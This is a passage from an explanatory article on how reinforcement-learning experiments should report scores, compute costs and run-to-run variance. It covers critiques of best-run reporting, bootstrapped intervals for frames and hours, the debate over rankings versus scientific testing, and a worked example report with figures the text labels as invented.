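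Some researchers defend reporting the best run because a user could also train several agents and keep the best. Agarwal and colleagues reply that "run it N times and keep the best" is a different algorithm, which needs several trials of its own. Its reported frames and device-hours should also include all N runs. Likewise, A3C's results from the best five of 50 runs should be reported with the frames and device-hours of all 50.

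### Uncertainty in frames and hours

Researchers now often give intervals for scores, but seldom for the frames or hours needed to reach one. Those figures are just as uncertain, and sometimes more so. As a rough rule,

uncertainty in frames = uncertainty in score / slope of the learning curve

If a score is uncertain by 30 points, the number of frames needed to reach a threshold is uncertain by 3 million where the learning curve rises by 10 points per million frames, and by 60 million where it has flattened to half a point per million. A threshold near an algorithm's final score therefore gives the least reliable speed comparison.

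Bootstrapping whole runs works better than this rule. It resamples each method's runs at random, finds the frames or hours needed to reach the threshold, and repeats this many times. The results can give an interval for either method or for the speed-up between them. Mnih and colleagues report speed-ups from extra threads, such as 12.5 for A3C, without intervals.

A confidence interval for the mean does not show how much single runs differ, because it narrows as runs are added while the spread between runs stays the same. In Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, about 30% of 100 PPO runs failed to learn to swing up a pendulum, and the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them.

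Failures like these also increase the number of steps needed to get a working agent. Each run lasted 10 million steps, so if 30% of runs fail and the user notices only at the end, one success takes an average of 1.43 runs, or 14.3 million steps. To have at least a 95% chance of one success, the user has to plan for three runs, or 30 million steps.

Tanaka and Mahmood suggest plotting every run faintly and highlighting the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Hamed and colleagues' wall-clock plots show all six runs but highlight only the best. They also used only the best run of each method to test how well policies transfer to altered physics.

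On average, the best of six runs is about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so highlighting it favours the method with the larger spread. In Tanaka and Mahmood's control tasks, the average standard deviation was 11 points out of 100 for PPO and about 6.5 for SAC and TD-MPC2. The best of six runs would therefore be about 14 points above the mean for PPO and about 8 for the others. This is only an illustration, because those PPO runs used one copy of the task and Hamed and colleagues used 2,048.

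### Whether ranking is the right aim

Jordan and colleagues argue that researchers rely too much on rankings. They surveyed 144 reinforcement-learning papers from a major 2022 conference, excluding purely theoretical ones. Benchmark comparisons appeared in 91% of the papers, but experiments designed to explain how an algorithm works appeared in only 35%. Rankings take a lot of computation to establish reliably, and they show which algorithm performed best but not why.

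Jordan and colleagues prefer what they call *scientific testing*, and illustrate it with exploration methods. In a small grid of four rooms, they compared agents that receive bonus rewards for trying unfamiliar actions with agents that begin episodes in rarely visited places. They measured each agent's score from the start and how close its policy came to the best possible one in every position on the grid. Varying the starting place improved the policy over much more of the grid than the bonus rewards did, which a ranking by score would not have shown. No agent came close to the best policy everywhere.

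This approach also works when there is only enough computation for one run. A researcher can pause the run, switch the exploration method, train briefly, measure the change, and then restore the paused agent to try another method.

Other critics doubt that the benchmarks measure the right thing. Castro shows that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can depend on which Atari games are chosen, and wants researchers to stop focusing solely on performance. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), which discusses benchmarks using the Hopper robot as its main example, calls for more work on what they represent. Without that work, a win on 26 games is little evidence of how an algorithm will perform on a robot or a language model.

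However, an explanation found in a grid of four rooms may fail in a network with millions of weights, and only a larger test can reveal this. Jordan and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for checking that an idea still works at scale. Someone who has to train a robot next week needs to know which method will work in the time available, but not necessarily why.

The critics' case is strongest against small leads in a single average score and weaker against comparisons of resource use, where the gaps are often fivefold or more and a few runs can establish them. One experiment can also compare both scores and resource use, as Such and colleagues did with random search.

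### A worked model of a full report

Suppose a group compares a value-based method, V, with a policy-gradient method, G, on ten Atari games. All the figures below are invented. The group tunes both methods on three other games, so that no test game influences the settings, and gives each the same number of GPU-hours for tuning.

| | V | G |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 10 on each of 10 games | 10 on each of 10 games |
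| Scoring | Sticky actions, last 100 training episodes | Same |
| Hardware | One GPU and 16 CPU cores (models named), one run at a time | Same |
| Multiply-adds per forward pass | 9.35 million | 9.35 million |
| Settings tried | 4, in full-length runs on 3 games | 20, in full-length runs on 3 games |
| Search | 240 GPU-hours, 2.4 billion frames | 240 GPU-hours, 12 billion frames |
| Forward passes per final run | 850 million | 200 million |
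| Backward passes per final run | 400 million | 150 million |
| Operations per final run | 1.65 billion U | 500 million U |
| All final runs | 2,000 GPU-hours, 20 billion frames | 400 GPU-hours, 20 billion frames |

The results table has both a frame axis and a time axis. Scores are IQMs with 95% stratified bootstrap intervals.

| Game frames | V: hours | V: score | G: hours | G: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
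| 10 million | 1 | 20% (16–24) | 0.2 | 6% (4–8) |
| 50 million | 5 | 70% (62–78) | 1 | 35% (30–41) |
| 100 million | 10 | 95% (86–105) | 2 | 70% (61–79) |
| 200 million | 20 | 115% (104–127) | 4 | 110% (97–122) |

The group also gives the resources each method needs to reach 70%, with intervals:

| To reach 70% | V | G |
|---|---|---|
| Game frames | 50 million (44–67) | 100 million (88–125) |
| Hours | 5.0 (4.4–6.7) | 2.0 (1.8–2.5) |
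| Operations | 410 million U | 250 million U |

V needs half as many frames as G, but G needs 40% of V's time and about 60% of its operations. For both frames and hours, the intervals for V and G are far enough apart to trust the result. At 200 million frames, V leads by 5 points, but the interval for the difference runs from −12 to 22, so the group doesn't name a winner on final score.

It also publishes the score of every run, because averages hide failures. For each game, it plots all ten runs and highlights the worst, a middle one and the best. Of V's 100 runs, 3 ended no better than random play, compared with 12 of G's.

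The tuning rows matter to anyone training an agent on a new game. If the published settings work there, G takes 4 hours to train an agent and V takes 20. If the user has to repeat the tuning search, G needs 20 runs of 4 hours and V needs 4 runs of 20 hours, so both take 80 hours on one machine.
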